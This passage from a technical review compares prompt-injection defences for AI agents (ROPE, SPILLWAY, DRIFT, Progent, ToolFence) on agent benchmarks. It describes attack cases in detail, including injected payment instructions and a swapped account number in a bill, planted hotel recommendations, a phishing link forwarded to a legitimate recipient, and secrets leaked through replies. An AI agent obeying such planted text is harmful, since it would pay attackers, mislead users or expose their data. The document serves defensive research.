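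Approving every call that only reads is risky on the web, where opening a page can leak private data. A planner that hasn't read anything may also have to guess details such as an email address. In one test with no attacker, a user asked the agent to summarise a document that Lily had shared by email and to send her the summary. DRIFT's planner made up an address for Lily. When the agent tried to use the real address from her email, DRIFT blocked it, and the summary went to the made-up one.

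### Which sources may supply a value

ROPE checks where the sensitive values in each tool call came from, without predicting the agent's steps. Sensitive values are those an attacker could use to do harm, such as the recipient of a payment or a new password. Ma, Xiao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 list these values for every tool, and then reviewed the list.

ROPE trusts the user's request and identity, content from an authenticated source that the user named, and the user's records, such as a shop's log of past orders. A model called the router reads the request before the agent reads any outside text, and adjusts the default rule for a sensitive value when the task requires it.

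| Rule | Values that ROPE accepts | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | Those in the user's request | A new password |
| Request or named source | Also those in, say, an email from Alice's verified address | The recipient of a payment |
| Request or own records | Also those in the user's records | The order to refund |
| Fixed value | One that the router took from the request | A repository the user asked to delete |
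| Free | Any | The wording of an email |

Ordinary software then allows a call to tool f only if every sensitive value x_p in it satisfies

$$x_p \in \mathrm{Adm}_t(\pi(f,p))$$

where π(f,p) is the rule for that value and Adm_t is the set of values the rule accepts at step t. The set can grow when the agent opens Alice's emails, but nothing in a stranger's email can enlarge it, except under the "free" rule, which accepts anything.

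This makes ROPE much harder than a classifier to defeat by rewording. Ma, Xiao and colleagues prove that rewording an injection can't change whether ROPE accepts a particular value, though it can change what the agent tries to do. The proof assumes that the platform labels its sources truthfully, and ROPE protects only the values on the list.

With ROPE, at most 0.3% of the attacks in AgentDyn succeeded on any of four models. When there was no attack, the agent finished 21.7% to 45.0% of its tasks, depending on the model, compared with 36.7% to 65.0% without a defence. That is a considerable loss, but on every model the agent finished more tasks with ROPE than with the tool filter, Progent or DRIFT.

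ROPE refuses a legitimate value when it appears only in text that an attacker could have written. Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, 215 tasks failed without an attack, and this happened in 83 of them. ROPE also needs a good router. When each of three cheaper models replaced Opus 4.8 as the router, a GPT-4o-mini agent's clean utility on AgentDyn fell from 36.7% to between 20.0% and 23.3%, and the attack success rate rose to as much as 5.8%.

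### Joining a sanitiser to a destination check

Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) combined the two approaches in *SPILLWAY*. Their system removes suspicious text before the agent reads it and separately checks the destination of anything the agent tries to send.

The check relies on the form in which tools return results. An email has separate fields for its sender, recipients and body. A stranger can write anything in the body, but the mail system fills in the sender. SPILLWAY uses this difference as follows:

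1. It collects names, addresses and account numbers from typed fields, which are fields that can hold only one kind of value, such as a sender or a channel.
2. A sanitiser removes text that matches its rules for instructions aimed at an agent, and keeps a copy of what it removed.
3. The agent reads the rest and proposes a tool call.
4. The check allows the call if the user named the destination, or if a typed field supplied it and it doesn't also appear in free text. A few fixed rules admit other destinations, such as a contact detail of someone the user named.
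5. A small language model can reconsider some refusals, but never one whose destination is in the removed text.

Steps 1 to 4 use no language model apart from the agent, so the system is fast. In a test on two groups of tasks with no attacks, SPILLWAY called its judge less than once every two tasks on average, while DRIFT added nearly ten model calls per task.

Lim and colleagues compared the defences on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks with three models, using one fixed attack. The results are averages over the 12 combinations of model and task group. An attack counts as a success only if the agent sent something to a destination the user never named.

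| Defence | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .540 | .417 | .305 |
| Injection detector | .332 | .230 | .060 |
| Spotlighting | .528 | .403 | .283 |
| Progent | .437 | .371 | .031 |
| DRIFT | .460 | .453 | .016 |
| ROPE | .395 | .345 | .005 |
| SPILLWAY | .522 | .474 | .000 |

None of the 2,847 attacks succeeded against SPILLWAY, and the agent kept 97% of its clean utility. The injection detector did worse than every tool limit on all three measures, which supports checking actions.

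The comparison's setup favours SPILLWAY. SPILLWAY's developers ran the tests on GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen models, and these weak models also had to write Progent's rules and act as ROPE's router. When Opus 4.8 did the routing for a GPT-4o-mini agent, ROPE's utility under attack on AgentDojo was .530, still below SPILLWAY's .612 but much closer. Most results come from a single run, so the two-point gap between DRIFT and SPILLWAY under attack is too small to show which finishes more work. The comparison also omits CaMeL, the quarantine system described earlier.

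SPILLWAY's guarantee covers only destinations, and it assumes attackers can write only in free text. Someone also has to mark which fields hold destinations whenever the agent gets a new set of tools.

A less secure defence can be better value if it finishes more tasks. In the invented mail example, one email in 1,000 is malicious and a successful attack costs $10,000. On the table's figures, replacing DRIFT with ROPE would prevent about 11 cents of expected loss per task but leave another 6.5% of tasks unfinished. The change would be worthwhile only if a finished task were worth less than about $1.70. If an attack cost $1 million, that limit would be about $170.

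### What removing text adds to a tool limit

Lim and colleagues also tested the parts of SPILLWAY separately on Qwen3-8B. The destination check stopped every attack by itself, so the sanitiser couldn't lower the attack success rate further. But the sanitiser raised utility under attack by .105 on workplace-chat tasks and .100 on travel tasks. Without it, an agent that reads an injection may keep proposing the attacker's calls, have each one refused and never get back to the user's request.

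The same thing happened with an attack that imitates the format of a chat message. ROPE blocked most of the attacker's calls, but the hijacked agent finished only about 16% of the office and workplace-chat tasks. With SPILLWAY, which removed the imitation messages, the agent finished 42.1% of the office tasks and 33.3% of the workplace-chat tasks.

DRIFT provides some independent support. One of its components masks instructions in tool results that conflict with the user's request. Adding it raised utility under attack from 45.8% to 50.9% and lowered the attack success rate from 5.4% to 1.4%, while utility without attacks fell by about one point. Masking without the plan and checks that limit tool use left the attack success rate at 9.0%, so those limits still provided much of the protection.

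The size of the gain is uncertain. One of SPILLWAY's removal rules matches the template of the fixed attack used in the main test, so the sanitiser was almost certain to catch it. Lim and colleagues also replayed attacks that Ma, Li and colleagues had developed against Progent using a rewriting model. In this test, SPILLWAY raised utility under attack from .329 with no defence to .536 on travel tasks, but only from .524 to .562 on workplace chat, and it made almost no difference in banking.

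Removing text can also make an agent finish fewer tasks. In a small variant of the office test, Qwen3-8B finished 61.1% of its tasks under attack with the destination check alone and 54.8% with the full system. Even with the sanitiser, it finished fewer workplace-chat tasks under the fixed attack than without any defence (28.6% compared with 41.9%). An operator should therefore test the destination check and the sanitiser separately on its own tasks before adopting both.

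### Harm that tool limits can't stop

Limiting an agent's tools can't block an attack that only changes the agent's answer. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a hotel recommendation, where one hotel's listing contains an injected instruction to choose that hotel. The agent only has to read listings and reply, so every tool call is legitimate.

Ma, Xiao and colleagues looked at all 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in their fixed-attack tests:

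- In 23, the agent recommended a hotel that the attacker wanted to promote, without any tool call.
- In 21, the agent put the attacker's content into an action that ROPE had good reason to allow. In one case, the user asked the agent to summarise an article for Alice, and the agent also sent her a phishing link from the article. The user had chosen Alice, so the destination was correct.
- In seven, the user had left a sensitive value to text that the attacker could write.

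Shi, He and colleagues leave attacks on an agent's answers outside Progent's scope, along with attacks that steer it towards one product among several acceptable ones. SPILLWAY tries to delete planted endorsements from the final answer, but its guarantee doesn't cover them. A sanitiser that recognises an injection and removes it before the model reads it can prevent some of this harm, but it can't help when a hotel lies about its star rating.

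Restricting tools also doesn't prevent dangerous advice, since a chatbot can explain how to make a nerve agent using only text. Tool limits can stop an AI agent from running an attack on a company's network, but the user can copy the attack code from its answer and run it elsewhere. The relevant control in these cases is a filter on requests and answers.

Restricting tools only partly protects secrets. A destination check can stop an agent from emailing a password to a stranger. But if a customer-service agent has an internal access code in its context and the customer is the attacker, the agent can leak the code in an ordinary reply.

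### Paying the bill in a file

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file but doesn't give the account number. The table shows how the controls differ on three versions of that file if each control works as designed. The first version is genuine. In the second, an attacker has left the bill intact but added a line telling AI assistants to send the money to a different account. In the third, the attacker has changed only the supplier's account number.

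| Control | Genuine bill | Added instruction | Changed account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that blocks the file | The agent pays, unless there is a false alarm | The agent pays nobody | The agent pays the attacker |
| Sanitiser | The agent pays | The sanitiser deletes the line and the agent pays the supplier | The agent pays the attacker |
| Tool filter | The agent pays | The agent may pay the attacker | The agent pays the attacker |
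| Destination check that accepts only the request and named senders | The agent can't pay | The agent can't pay | The agent can't pay |
| Destination check that also accepts past payees | The agent pays a known supplier | The agent can pay only a known supplier | The agent can't pay the attacker |

The detector and the sanitiser look for instructions, so they miss an attack that changes only a number. The tool filter can't stop this attack either, because the user asked for a payment and the agent needs the payment tool to make it. The filter could still stop an injection aimed at changing the user's password, since paying a bill doesn't require the password-changing tool.

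A strict destination check prevents both thefts but also blocks payment of the genuine bill. In one AgentDyn task with no attacker present, ROPE refused to let an agent pay an electricity bill because the company's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE treats ordinary files as untrusted, even when the user names them.

Li, Cao and Xiao make the opposite choice in their system, ToolFence. If the user asks the agent to pay whoever the bill names, the bill becomes the permitted source for the account number. ToolFence can then pay the genuine bill and reject a different account suggested in another message. It would presumably also pay an account that an attacker had written into the bill. The main question is whether a user who names a file also vouches for its contents. They probably do for a note they wrote yesterday, but probably not for a bill that arrived by email.

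SPILLWAY falls between the two. Its check blocks an account number found only in the bill, but its judge can overrule the check because the user clearly wanted to pay someone. In this task, the judge approved a payment to the attacker's account when the sanitiser was off. When it was on, the sanitiser removed the text containing that account number, so the judge had no such payment to approve. This combination works only if the removal rules match the text around the fraudulent number, so a forged bill that looked entirely ordinary could still reach the judge.

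The safest arrangement is probably to pay known suppliers automatically and to ask a person about any new account. That person needs to check the account number against a source other than the bill.

### Matching controls to the reasons for withholding

Limits on tools overlap with limits on inputs when a tool reads something, because removing the tool also withholds whatever it would have returned. For example, an agent without web search can't find an answer key online. The table lists the four reasons for withholding an input and the controls that address each one.

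| Reason to withhold | Controls on text | Controls on actions | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input could take over the model | Source rules, sanitisers, quarantine | Tool filters, rules for each call, destination checks, confirmation before irreversible actions | A stranger changes a fact, and the agent repeats it or acts on it |
| The input asks for dangerous help | Classifiers on requests and answers, fallback to a weaker model | Limits on running code, where the harm needs a tool | A user rewords the request or splits it into harmless parts |
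| The input holds a secret | Leaving the secret out, blocking the file in the operating system, searching for the exact string | Software that adds a login key after the model has written the call, destination checks | A copy remains elsewhere, or a hijacked agent misuses an account that is already open |
| The input would spoil the model's judgement | A rule for the particular task that removes the text | No search tool or internet access during the task | The model remembers the missing fact or works it out |
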